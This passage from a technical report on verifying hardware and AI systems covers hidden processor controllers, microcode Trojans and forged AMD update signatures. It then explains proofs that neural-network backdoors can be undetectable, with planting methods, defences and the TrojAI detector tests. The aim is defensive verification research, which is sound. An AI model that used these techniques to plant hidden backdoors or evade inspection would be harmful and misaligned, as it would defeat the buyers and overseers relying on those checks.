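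Some designers of warhead verification equipment would rather avoid digital chips than check them. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* points out that an information barrier moves the problem from the warhead to the barrier, which both sides must then certify and search for hidden functions. It proposes removing the digitiser and computer and giving inspectors only two kinds of neutron count instead of a full spectrum. This would leave no digital hardware to authenticate, though both countries would presumably still have to check the analogue parts.

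## What do hidden controllers and microcode in commercial processors leave unexamined?

A commercial processor comes with its own software, and photographing or sampling chips doesn't show what most of that software does. Part of it runs on small separate computers that start before the operating system and keep running alongside it. Another part, microcode, determines how the processor carries out instructions. The vendor usually signs this code, publishes little of it, and can replace it after a buyer has approved the machine. The code has the access a backdoor would need, though nobody has publicly shown that any of it contains a planted one.

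### Intel's Management Engine

The Management Engine is a computer inside Intel's chipset, the chip that connects the main processor to most other devices. Researchers at the security firm Positive Technologies reverse-engineered version 11 in 2017. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* reports that this version has its own processor core and runs a modified copy of MINIX, a small operating system. Almost all communication between the main processor and external devices goes through the chipset, so the engine can reach nearly all the data on the computer.

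Intel signs the firmware, and a program in the chipset's read-only memory checks the signature at start-up. The researchers couldn't read that program, so they studied what they took to be a copy of it in pre-release firmware from the internet. Intel had also compressed the other modules with unpublished tables, which the researchers had to reconstruct before they could read any code.

An owner can't remove the engine completely, because it sets up the hardware, manages power and starts the main processor. A volunteer project called me_cleaner deletes as much of the engine's firmware as it can. It could shrink earlier versions to 90 kilobytes, but version 11 only to 650 kilobytes. A computer with the reduced firmware may shut down after about half an hour.

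The researchers found a more reliable switch in configuration files from Intel's tools for motherboard makers. A comment beside one field mentioned the High Assurance Platform, a programme linked to the National Security Agency. When they set this field, the engine stopped responding to commands. In this mode, the start-up module still prepares the hardware and starts the main processor, but then waits in a loop instead of launching the rest of the engine's software. Intel confirmed that it had added the switch for equipment makers whose customer was evaluating the programme. It had done only limited testing of the switch and didn't officially support it.

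The program in read-only memory and four modules still run when the switch is on, so a backdoor in any of these would survive. Positive Technologies is confident that the engine can't leave this mode, because the researchers found no code that would let it. The switch also changes a setting in Boot Guard, Intel's check on start-up firmware, and the researchers couldn't find out what the setting does. In a mailing-list message also titled *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, Pearson (2017) objected to the word "disabled" because an attacker could still exploit the remaining code.

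### AMD's Secure Processor

AMD's equivalent, introduced in 2013, is the Secure Processor, formerly the Platform Security Processor. According to *faulTPM* (2023), it loads the first start-up firmware into memory and starts the main processor cores. It can also run a software version of the trusted platform module, a component that stores a computer's secret keys.

AMD supplies and signs the Secure Processor's firmware, which includes a proprietary operating system. The firmware is in the same flash memory as the BIOS, the software that starts the computer, so anyone can copy it. But *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that AMD encrypts important parts of it on servers with Zen 3 processors, so an inspector couldn't read those parts from a copy. Like the Management Engine, the Secure Processor can't be removed, though Pearson says owners can limit both to some extent.

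Researchers ran their own code on Zen 2 and Zen 3 Secure Processors by briefly lowering the supply voltage to cause an error at the right moment. This requires physical access. The technique could help an inspector examine the part, but someone in a repair depot could also use it to tamper with the part. On some earlier chips, researchers found a flaw in the Secure Processor's read-only memory. AMD can't fix it because nobody can rewrite that memory after manufacture.

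### Baseboard controllers in servers

Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart, repair or reinstall the machine remotely. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that the controller runs outside the operating system's control and can access all the server's resources. An attacker who takes it over can rewrite the server's start-up firmware, or damage the hardware by raising its voltage. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in emphasising them, but it has also demonstrated some. In 2019, it showed how an attacker could put malicious controller firmware on a rented cloud server, where it would remain for the next customer.

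Many server makers use MegaRAC, controller software from AMI. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it that lets a remote attacker become an administrator without a password. The controller accepted requests that appeared to come from the server it managed, and an outsider could fake that origin. On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active attacks. It was the first baseboard controller flaw in the catalogue. Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

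AMI's flaw, like the D-Link router backdoor, could let an attacker take over the machine. D-Link's login bypass was plainly deliberate, but nobody has shown that AMI's flaw was.

Owners have more control over a baseboard controller than over the engines inside the processor or chipset. They can put it on an isolated network or unplug its network port, but removing it is usually impractical because servers depend on it to manage fans and power.

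### The Supermicro claims

In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company. They wrote that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the chips gave attackers access to the servers through the baseboard controller. The article relied on unnamed current and former officials and company employees.

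Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

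The attack is technically plausible. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, showed in late 2018 that a small device on the wire between a baseboard controller and its flash memory could alter the firmware as the controller loaded it. But in eight years nobody has publicly produced an altered Supermicro board, which counts against the story. An added component is much easier to photograph than a change inside a chip, and altered boards at almost 30 companies should have left some physical evidence. The story could still be true, since classified investigations may never become public and the outside firm tested only samples, but it is not an established case of hardware sabotage.

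### What microcode can do

A processor carries out simple instructions directly in hardware. For a complicated instruction, it runs a short program of micro-operations stored in read-only memory on the chip. Borrello, Easdon and colleagues (2023) report in *CustomProcessingUnit* that some instructions take more than 50 micro-operations.

Vendors correct errors in these programs by issuing updates. The BIOS or operating system gives the processor an update file, and the processor copies the new micro-operations into a small writable memory. It also records which addresses in the read-only memory the update replaces. When it reaches one of those addresses, it runs the new micro-operations instead.

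The writable memory that holds a microcode update loses its contents when the processor resets, so the computer has to load the update again each time it starts. An inspector who dismantled the processor would not find the update and would have to look for it in the computer's flash memory or on its disk.

In *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2019) worked out the microcode format of two older generations of AMD processors, K8 and K10, which lacked strong protection against forged updates. They then wrote malicious updates containing Trojans that an attacker could reach from a web page. An update for these processors can hold at most 32 groups of three micro-operations, so each Trojan fit within 96 micro-operations.

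### How much outsiders have read

Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues (2018), from the same group, also read a K8 processor's permanent microcode in *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses*. They started with electron-microscope pictures of the read-only memory, which software had converted to bits, but still had to find out which bits belonged to which instruction. To do this, they ran each group of micro-operations on a real processor and matched its effects against the results from an emulator. Dust on the chip caused some errors in the pictures that they couldn't correct.

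Kollenda and colleagues also propose a timing test for malicious updates. The inspector times every instruction with no update loaded, loads the update, and times them all again. Even one added group of micro-operations caused a measurable delay. The test can therefore find a Trojan that intercepts an instruction without triggering the Trojan, because the processor runs the added check every time it executes that instruction.

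But legitimate updates change timings too, so the test shows only that an instruction has changed. It could also miss an update that alters how the processor handles an undocumented internal setting. If the Trojan is in the permanent microcode, the first measurement already includes its delay, as with any golden reference that contains the Trojan. Kollenda and colleagues doubt that even complete microcode and documentation would be enough to determine whether a Trojan is present, since an attacker can disguise what code does.

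Newer processors are harder to study because vendors sign and often encrypt microcode updates. Researchers got around this on Intel's Goldmont, a line of low-power chips, by exploiting a flaw in the Management Engine to enter a debugging mode that normally requires Intel's key. They then copied the microcode and extracted the key that decrypts updates. According to a report on Slashdot, Intel replied that this didn't expose customers to attack and that the company doesn't rely on keeping such information secret.

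Borrello and colleagues used this access for the first public, independent security analysis of Intel's update routine. They found that the processor kept the update in an ordinary cache while decrypting it, which was a minor weakness they couldn't exploit. The result is mildly reassuring about Goldmont, but outsiders have managed such an analysis on only a few devices, and Intel has since patched the flaw that made it possible. The patch protects users but also prevents outsiders from inspecting the microcode of updated machines in the same way.

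### AMD's forgeable signatures

A processor that accepts only signed updates is safe from outsiders if the signature check works. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that its signature check did not work. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation.

The signature covers a short digest of the update instead of the whole file, which is secure only if nobody can create a different update with the same digest. AMD calculated the digest with CMAC, a function that uses a secret key, and anyone with the key can create such an update. Every processor must contain the key to check signatures, so extracting it from one chip would let an attacker forge updates for all chips with the same key. The researchers noticed that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example that NIST had printed in a public guideline, and that AMD had reused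 it until at least Zen 4.

Google's advisory, which Openwall (2025) reprinted, demonstrated the flaw with an update that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. A forged update could therefore weaken secret keys much as Becker and colleagues' dopant Trojan would, but without a malicious foundry or any change to the silicon.

An attacker needs administrator access to load a forged update. AMD had received no reports of such attacks, according to MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025). The flaw matters most to people who rent computers and want protection from the owner, because the owner already has administrator access. A contractor or depot worker might also have that access long enough to leave a malicious update in the start-up software.

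Random-number instructions can also fail by accident. In *RDSEED Failure on AMD “Zen 5” Processors*, AMD reports that two forms of the RDSEED instruction could return 0 too often while signalling that the number was valid. AMD planned to correct this with a microcode update.

### Searching for hidden instructions

Outsiders can also test whether a processor accepts instructions that its manual doesn't list. An x86 instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, and *Breaking The x86 ISA* (Domas, 2017) puts the number of possible instructions at about 1.3 × 10^36. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 4 × 10^19 years. Domas's program, sandsifter, finishes in about a day because it skips most variations that change only the data within an instruction.

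Domas later used it on the VIA C3, a processor sold for cash machines, shop tills and medical equipment, among other uses. *GOD MODE unlocked* (Domas, 2018) describes patents that suggested the chip might have a second core that could bypass its security checks, and a hidden setting to activate that core. Domas found about 1,300 internal control registers and timed how long the processor took to read each one. The timings narrowed these to 43 that seemed to have distinct functions, with 2,752 bits to test. A second computer switched the bits on one at a time for about a week and cut the power whenever the processor crashed.

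With all the harmless bits switched on, sandsifter found one new instruction, which gave access to the second core. Domas then spent three weeks running random commands on seven machines to learn the core's instruction set. A program that used the core could give itself full control of the computer.

Computing's *Security researcher claims Via C3 x86 CPUs contain hidden 'God mode'* reports that critics responded that the mode was a fully documented feature. Domas had been unable to find a developer manual. If the critics are right, the mode wasn't a deliberately hidden backdoor, but a buyer without the manual could easily have missed it.

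Domas's search worked because one bit was enough to enable the instruction. If VIA had also required a secret 64-bit value, his search would have been as hopeless as testing for any other trigger of that size. Intel processors have a similar restriction. Borrello and colleagues used two undocumented instructions on Goldmont chips to read and change the processor's internal parts, but the instructions work only in a debugging mode that normally requires Intel's key.

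### Certification and updates

An update can also invalidate a clean inspection. Suppose analysts have examined a targeting program, recompiled it and matched it bit for bit, and the processor later receives new microcode. The program's file is unchanged, so every comparison still succeeds, but an instruction it uses may now behave differently. The update can also invalidate a formal proof, which assumes that the processor still matches the model.

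A buyer who refuses all updates leaves known flaws in place. Intel, for example, used microcode updates to mitigate Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that let programs read data they shouldn't. The buyer therefore has to choose between code with a known weakness and new code that nobody outside the vendor has examined.

Fixing one flaw can require changes to several components, as AMD's signature flaw shows. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the flaw affects processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and a complete fix requires a new BIOS from the computer's manufacturer. AMD also had to update the Secure Processor's firmware, and the Linux kernel needed changes to choose the right microcode. A computer with the old BIOS can't load AMD's newer microcode, so an updated kernel falls back on the last compatible release, from October 2025. As of April 2026, Ubuntu had finished this work for its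 newest version but not for earlier ones. To keep a certificate valid, analysts would have had to re-examine each of these components.

Even the people who find a flaw may not get to examine the patch. In January 2025, the computer maker ASUS mentioned the AMD patch on a download page before the official announcement. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, wrote that this was the first time he had been allowed to see it.

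The Air Force bars general-purpose computers from components that affect critical signals, which keeps most of these problems out of a weapon's firing circuits. The rule doesn't cover the warning sensors and decision aids of nuclear command and control, which are more likely to use commercial servers.

### What a buyer can do

The easiest step is to turn off what the machine doesn't need. A buyer can use the switch that disables the Management Engine and unplug the baseboard controller's network port. The buyer can also record the exact version of every firmware file and microcode update, and test each new version on a spare machine before installing it on the others. These measures prevent unannounced changes and some remote attacks, but they don't reveal what the signed code does. A large customer might also persuade a vendor to provide the source code or add another switch, as equipment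 makers did with Intel.

Open firmware gives the buyer more code to read. Coreboot can replace the BIOS on some computers, and OpenBMC is an open-source system for baseboard controllers. A buyer can rebuild either from source and compare the result with what is installed. On recent Intel machines, however, coreboot still needs the signed Management Engine firmware and usually a closed Intel program that sets up the memory. Boot Guard can also prevent an owner from installing coreboot if the manufacturer has locked the computer to its own signing key. Open source code may still contain a mistake like the one in MegaRAC.

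Some vendors publish much more. Raptor, the company associated with Pearson, sells computers with IBM POWER9 processors and open-source start-up firmware. Few such machines are available, and software written for Intel or AMD processors has to be recompiled to run on them. Processors made before these engines existed are another option, but they also have drawbacks.

For a small control task, a buyer can often use a simple processor with no management engine and no way to update its microcode. Nobody can change its instructions remotely after certification, but this also prevents the vendor from correcting them. The buyer should still check what the chip contains, since the VIA C3 was also a small, inexpensive processor for embedded equipment. An open design such as Ibex lets analysts read the processor's whole design before manufacture, but they would need another way to find circuits the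 foundry altered.

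## Can a neural network's backdoor be provably undetectable?

A buyer can often examine all of a neural network's weights, which few buyers can do with a processor's microcode. But cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, even an inspector with all the weights can't reliably tell whether the trainer planted a backdoor. Most of the proofs assume that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they appear. They also cover rather unusual networks, and a buyer can defeat several of the backdoors by supplying the random numbers for training.

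### The inspector's game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first precise definitions of undetectable backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays another company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The bank can measure the network's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company may have kept a way to get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and could sell this service to applicants.

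The definitions involve three procedures. Train, the honest one, produces a classifier that outputs +1 or −1. Backdoor produces a similar classifier and a secret key. Activate uses the key to change any input slightly so that the backdoored classifier gives the opposite output. The key holder can therefore trigger the backdoor starting from any input, rather than needing one fixed value.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes the inspector's task as a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over a clean network or a backdoored one. The inspector, who knows how the attack works but not the secret key, has to guess which it is. If the guess is right with probability p, the inspector's advantage is |2p − 1|, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for someone who is always right. The backdoor is computationally undetectable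 if the advantage of every efficient inspector shrinks towards zero as the network grows. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

The game has a black-box version and a white-box version, in which the inspector gets all the weights.

### A hidden signature check

The black-box construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses a digital signature. Only someone with the signer's secret key can produce a signature, but anyone can check it with the matching verification key, which the signer publishes.

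The trainer can add a signature checker to any finished classifier and run it alongside. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message, and it overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so their answers don't change. To trigger the backdoor, the trainer signs the message part and writes the signature into the other part, for instance by altering the last digits in several fields of a loan application.

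Anyone who found even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagreed would have forged a signature. Reading the whole network doesn't help, because it contains only the verification key. A fixed 64-bit trigger is less secure, since anyone who sees it once can reuse it. With signatures, each message needs its own, so an adversary who intercepts a thousand triggered inputs still can't make another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

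The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, though nobody has proved it.

A white-box inspector has a much better chance. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, 2026) think that someone with the weights could easily discover it. The inspector could then reject the network without knowing any of its triggers. However, some signature checkers fit into a network only four layers deep, so a checker might not stand out much in a very large network.

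A buyer can't rely on a little more training to damage the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent, the standard method, changes none of its weights. The rebuilt network needs one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size. Weights that stay the same during training would be a warning sign, though.

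### Random weights with a secret direction

The white-box construction applies to a method called Random Fourier Features. It produces a network with one hidden layer, which computes

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ·x means multiplying the matching entries of gᵢ and x and adding the results. The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random and never changes them, so the training data affect only the output weights wᵢ.

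A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector s, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every term in the sum, and so the sign of the answer.

The vectors gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction s and look like ordinary random vectors in every other direction. Someone who knew s would see the layers at once. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient inspector who could detect the layers without knowing s could also solve certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and have used them to build encryption that is expected to withstand quantum computers.

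Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for networks that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The construction relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random data vary slightly more along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

In both constructions, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Checking the code and data would not reveal the backdoor. Inspecting the random numbers afterwards would not reveal it either, because no efficient test can distinguish them from untampered ones.

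These backdoors are easier to steal than the signature check. The trainer adds the same s every time, so anyone who obtains an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to recover s and use the backdoor too. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors can survive further training.

### Larger networks and weaker guarantees

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to a much wider range of networks, including language models. They convert a network into a Boolean circuit, add a backdoor, scramble the circuit and convert it back. The scrambling method, indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs it came from, if both have the same size and behave identically. This guarantee doesn't directly cover a backdoored network and its clean original, because they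 behave differently, and Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that it would not be enough by itself.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the scheme by Kalavasis and colleagues requires even an honest trainer to deliver a network containing obfuscated circuits. An ordinary trainer has no reason to do this, and a buyer could refuse such networks. The method is also far too slow for practical use.

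Two papers from May 2026 deal with the kinds of image classifier that people use in practice. Choudhary and colleagues alter only the last few layers of a finished classifier. In each of these layers, they choose a secret direction that involves few coordinates, add random multiples of it to some of the weights, and then hide the change with ordinary random noise. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 of its 255 brightness levels. It shifts the network's internal signal along the first secret direction, and each altered layer passes the shift on to the next until the network gives the answer the attacker wants.

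On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on a Vision Transformer, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. On ResNet-18, an older type of network, the trigger worked 93.5% of the time, but accuracy on clean images fell from 86.8% to 78.3%, which a buyer might notice. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of just 0.12.

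A proof of undetectability needs a clean network for comparison. Goldwasser and colleagues could use freshly drawn random weights, but a finished classifier has one particular set of weights. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored network with the same network with only the noise added. They prove that telling them apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the noisy network. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that any sound detector must accept the noisy network because it gives the same answers as the original. That is a reasonable argument about detectors that never raise a false alarm, but a buyer can tolerate false alarms. If the noise is noticeable, the buyer can reject every network that contains it and lose nothing, since honest suppliers don't need to add it.

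The claim that the noisy network is equivalent to the original is also stronger than the evidence. The proof covers only inputs that the original classifies by a clear margin, and in tests the two networks agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images. The theorem shows that the inspector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but not how quickly, so it gives no figure for any particular network.

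A network that can tell ships from trucks must already have an internal direction that separates them. Instead of adding a random direction, Eggen and colleagues find this one and amplify the final weights along it. They then compute a pattern that pushes a ship towards "truck". With ResNet-18, the pattern fooled the original network 33% of the time and the altered one 93% of the time, while overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. In other cases the backdoor made little difference. With a Vision Transformer, a pattern that made it classify cars as trucks worked 91% of the time without the backdoor and 95% with it.

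Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but haven't proved it. The proofs for random weights don't apply here, because the direction isn't random and an inspector could estimate it. The conjecture also assumes that the inspector can't train clean networks for comparison, though a defence ministry probably could.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing power can't expose

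All these guarantees would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problems. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor that is statistically undetectable, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power would gain very little. It works for networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A of normally distributed random numbers, which compresses n numbers into a much smaller number m. Training never changes this layer.
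2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a bounded factor.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

The dishonest trainer first chooses a secret vector z, with each entry randomly set to +1 or −1. The trainer then draws each row of A as usual, except that the row's dot product with z must be almost exactly zero. Adding z to any input then barely changes the first layer's output. The later layers can't magnify small differences very much, so the final outputs are almost identical too.

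An honestly generated matrix almost certainly also has vectors like z. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose the signs, and for a few of them the numbers in every row will nearly cancel by chance. An inspector with unlimited computing power could try them all and find one, but this wouldn't show that anybody had planted it. The honest and dishonest trainers deliver networks with the same weakness, but only the dishonest trainer knows where it is.

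The match is imperfect because the dishonest method slightly favours matrices with more of these vectors. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the mismatch by total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any inspector could have. They prove that it is √(m/n), up to constants and a logarithmic factor. This part of the proof needs no hardness assumption.

The backdoor's strength is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference the key holder ever gets by adding z. A strength above 1 means the key holder can always get two outputs closer together than an efficient outsider can. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least of order 2^(n/m)/√(nm), divided by the distortion of the later layers and some smaller factors.

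The leading terms depend heavily on how much the first layer compresses its input. The first row below is hypothetical, and the others use the sizes from two of the experiments by Bogdanov and colleagues.

| Case | n | m | Distance: √(m/n) | Strength: 2^(n/m)/√(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100 × 100 pixel image reduced to 100 numbers | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | about 10^27 |
| A test of three search methods | 100 | 10 | 0.32 | about 32 |
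| A network for small pictures of clothes | 784 | 256 | 0.57 | about 0.02 |

In the first case, if the distance were exactly 0.1, the best possible inspector would guess right 55% of the time. That is only slightly better than chance, but cryptographers normally want the advantage over chance to be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the size. With m = 100, the input would need 10^14 numbers to bring √(m/n) down to one in a million.

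One simple test achieves an advantage of this order. The condition on each row makes its weights slightly too small in magnitude on average, so the inspector can square all the weights in the first layer and add them up. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the total for an honest network would be about 1,000,000, with a typical random variation of about 1,400. The backdoor lowers the total by about 100, so the inspector would be right about 51% of the time. If the same trainer supplies many networks, each with its own planted matrix, the inspector can combine the results. With about 800 networks, the combined shortfall would be twice the typical random variation in the combined total. A trainer who planted the backdoor in only a few of them would be much harder to catch.

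Each further layer can reduce the strength of 10^27. Leaky ReLU, a common function, can reduce it by a factor of 100 per layer at its usual setting, so no guarantee would remain at about 14 layers. The true strength could be greater, since the theorem gives only a lower limit.

The experiments go beyond what the theorem covers. With n = 100 and m = 10, the planted vector gave a first-layer output of about 1.6 × 10^−10, while the best of three search methods reached 0.03. That suggests a strength of over 100 million, compared with 32 from the leading term. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that a backdoor this strong is no longer statistically hidden, though they think it may still be computationally hidden. The network for clothes shows that the method runs on real images, but judging by its leading terms alone, the theorem guarantees almost nothing at that size. The researchers did not calculate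 the actual distance.

### How far the theorems reach

The backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues makes two different inputs look alike, but it doesn't let its owner choose the network's answer. It could be useful against a system that compares images, for example to check whether an object has changed, but it wouldn't let an attacker make a warning system display a flock of birds as a missile. The second constraint also excludes most ordinary classifiers, because layers that reduce an image to one of ten categories have to discard differences. The demonstration network therefore produced a list of numbers describing each picture instead of a category.

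Bogdanov and colleagues also report a problem with the cosine network from 2022, which they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing. Goldwasser and colleagues had written that only someone with the secret key could exploit the network's backdoor. But the backdoor's strength is below 1, meaning that somebody without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples (small deliberate changes that make a network go wrong) that are stronger than those the backdoor provides. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds, but the owner gains nothing from having the backdoor. The criticism doesn't affect the signature check, which nobody else can set off without forging a signature.

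The theorems show that a careful attacker can hide a backdoor in the kinds of network they cover, not that every backdoor is hidden. A careless attacker, or one who needs another kind of network, may leave traces that a good detector would find. For the networks the theorems cover, no amount of spending on detectors will produce one that always works, unless the hardness assumption is false or, in the statistical case, the distance is large.

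The theorems also limit tests for robustness. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and someone plants an undetectable backdoor in one of them. Every input to the backdoored classifier would then have an adversarial example nearby, yet no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from a robust one. A buyer could still insist on a checkable proof of robustness, as with formally verified software, because no valid proof could exist for the backdoored classifier. Such a proof is much harder to produce for a large network than for a small control program.

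### What if the buyer supplies the random numbers?

In the cosine and ReLU networks, and in the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, the trainer cheats only when drawing random numbers, so the buyer can prevent this by drawing them itself. For the network with the compressing first layer, the buyer would generate the matrix A and send it to the trainer. Training never changes that layer, so the buyer can easily check that the first layer of the delivered network matches A. A trainer who receives A has to search for a useful z like any outsider, and the hardness assumption implies that this search will fail.

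The trainer must not control the buyer's random number generator, since whoever chooses its output can use it to plant the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that if the trainer and buyer don't trust each other, several servers can generate the numbers together using a coin-flipping protocol, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Alternatively, the trainer could prove that the numbers were drawn correctly.

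This does not stop a trainer who alters the network afterwards. The signature check, the noisy perturbations of Choudhary and colleagues and the amplified directions of Eggen and colleagues all involve such alterations. To exclude them, the buyer has to verify the whole training run. A trainer can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data with agreed random numbers, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. If the training process can be made to give identical results, a buyer with enough computers could instead repeat it and compare the weights, much as people check a reproducible build.

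Both approaches need an agreed algorithm and agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that many buyers pay for the trainer's expertise as well as its computers. If the trainer decides how to train the network and on what data, the buyer has nothing to check the result against. If someone has poisoned the agreed data, even a faithful training run will produce the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

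A buyer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the network on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, the network will give nearly the same averaged answer with or without that change.

They prove that this works if the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next, since averaging would otherwise spoil them, and if the buyer has an upper limit on the size of the trigger. An attacker who knows how much noise the buyer adds can prepare a larger trigger, and a version of the signature check with error correction can tolerate some noise. Averaging also fails against the backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues, which makes answers too similar.

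*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that don't depend on the size of the trigger. Suppose, for example, that the network is meant to compute a linear function f, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The buyer picks a random r, runs the network on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. If r varies widely enough, each of these inputs looks like an ordinary random input, and the network never receives the trigger that an attacker put in x. If the network is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the subtraction gives a wrong result at most 2% of the time, and the buyer can repeat it with other values of r and take the most common result.

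This needs no access to the weights and works even if the backdoor is undetectable, but the correct answers must be close to a linear function or a polynomial. A less efficient method, which cleans the whole network at once, requires them to be close to a function with a few large Fourier components, which are simple wave-like patterns. These conditions concern the task, so an attacker can't break them by altering the network. But there is no reason to expect recognising a missile in sensor data to meet them.

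### When can a defender recognise the trigger?

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. In the paper's game, the trigger is drawn at random from the usual inputs. The attacker then changes a function's answer to the trigger while leaving its answers to almost all other inputs unchanged. The defender receives the altered function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

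If functions of this kind are easy to learn from examples, the defender can detect the backdoor's trigger. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, trains a fresh copy on its answers, and compares the two on the input being checked. The random examples will almost certainly miss the few inputs on which the attacker changed the function, so the copy learns the original behaviour. If the copy and the suspect function disagree, the input is probably the trigger.

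If computing power is unlimited, the defender's success depends mainly on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The larger the VC dimension, the fewer inputs the attacker can change before the defence fails. If computing power is limited, any class that is efficiently learnable is also efficiently defendable, but the reverse isn't true. Defence is easier than learning for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

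Christiano and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for circuits in general. A large enough neural network can simulate any circuit, so under the same assumption no efficient defence works for all networks. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend, but nobody has proved this.

The favourable results also depend on the trigger being random. A fresh copy is reliable only on typical inputs, so an attacker who can choose the trigger may find one on which the copy is also wrong.

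## How well do detectors find backdoors in trained networks?

The undetectability theorems apply to backdoors built with cryptographic techniques. In most published experiments, attackers use a cruder method and train a network on examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer. This often leaves traces in the weights or in how the network responds. Detectors can find most of these backdoors if the backdoors are of a familiar kind. There is much less evidence about how well detectors find unfamiliar kinds, and very little about how well they work against attackers who know how the detector works.

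### TrojAI's withheld models

The largest body of test results comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's web page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a network that classifies people as soldiers or civilians but labels anyone wearing a military patch a civilian. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how the programme tested detectors.

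The test team trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. They included image classifiers, object detectors, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. In each round, the team published some labelled networks for developers to practise on and kept the rest on computers at NIST. Developers sent in their detectors as self-contained software packages that ran offline, so nobody could look at the withheld networks or adjust a detector by hand.

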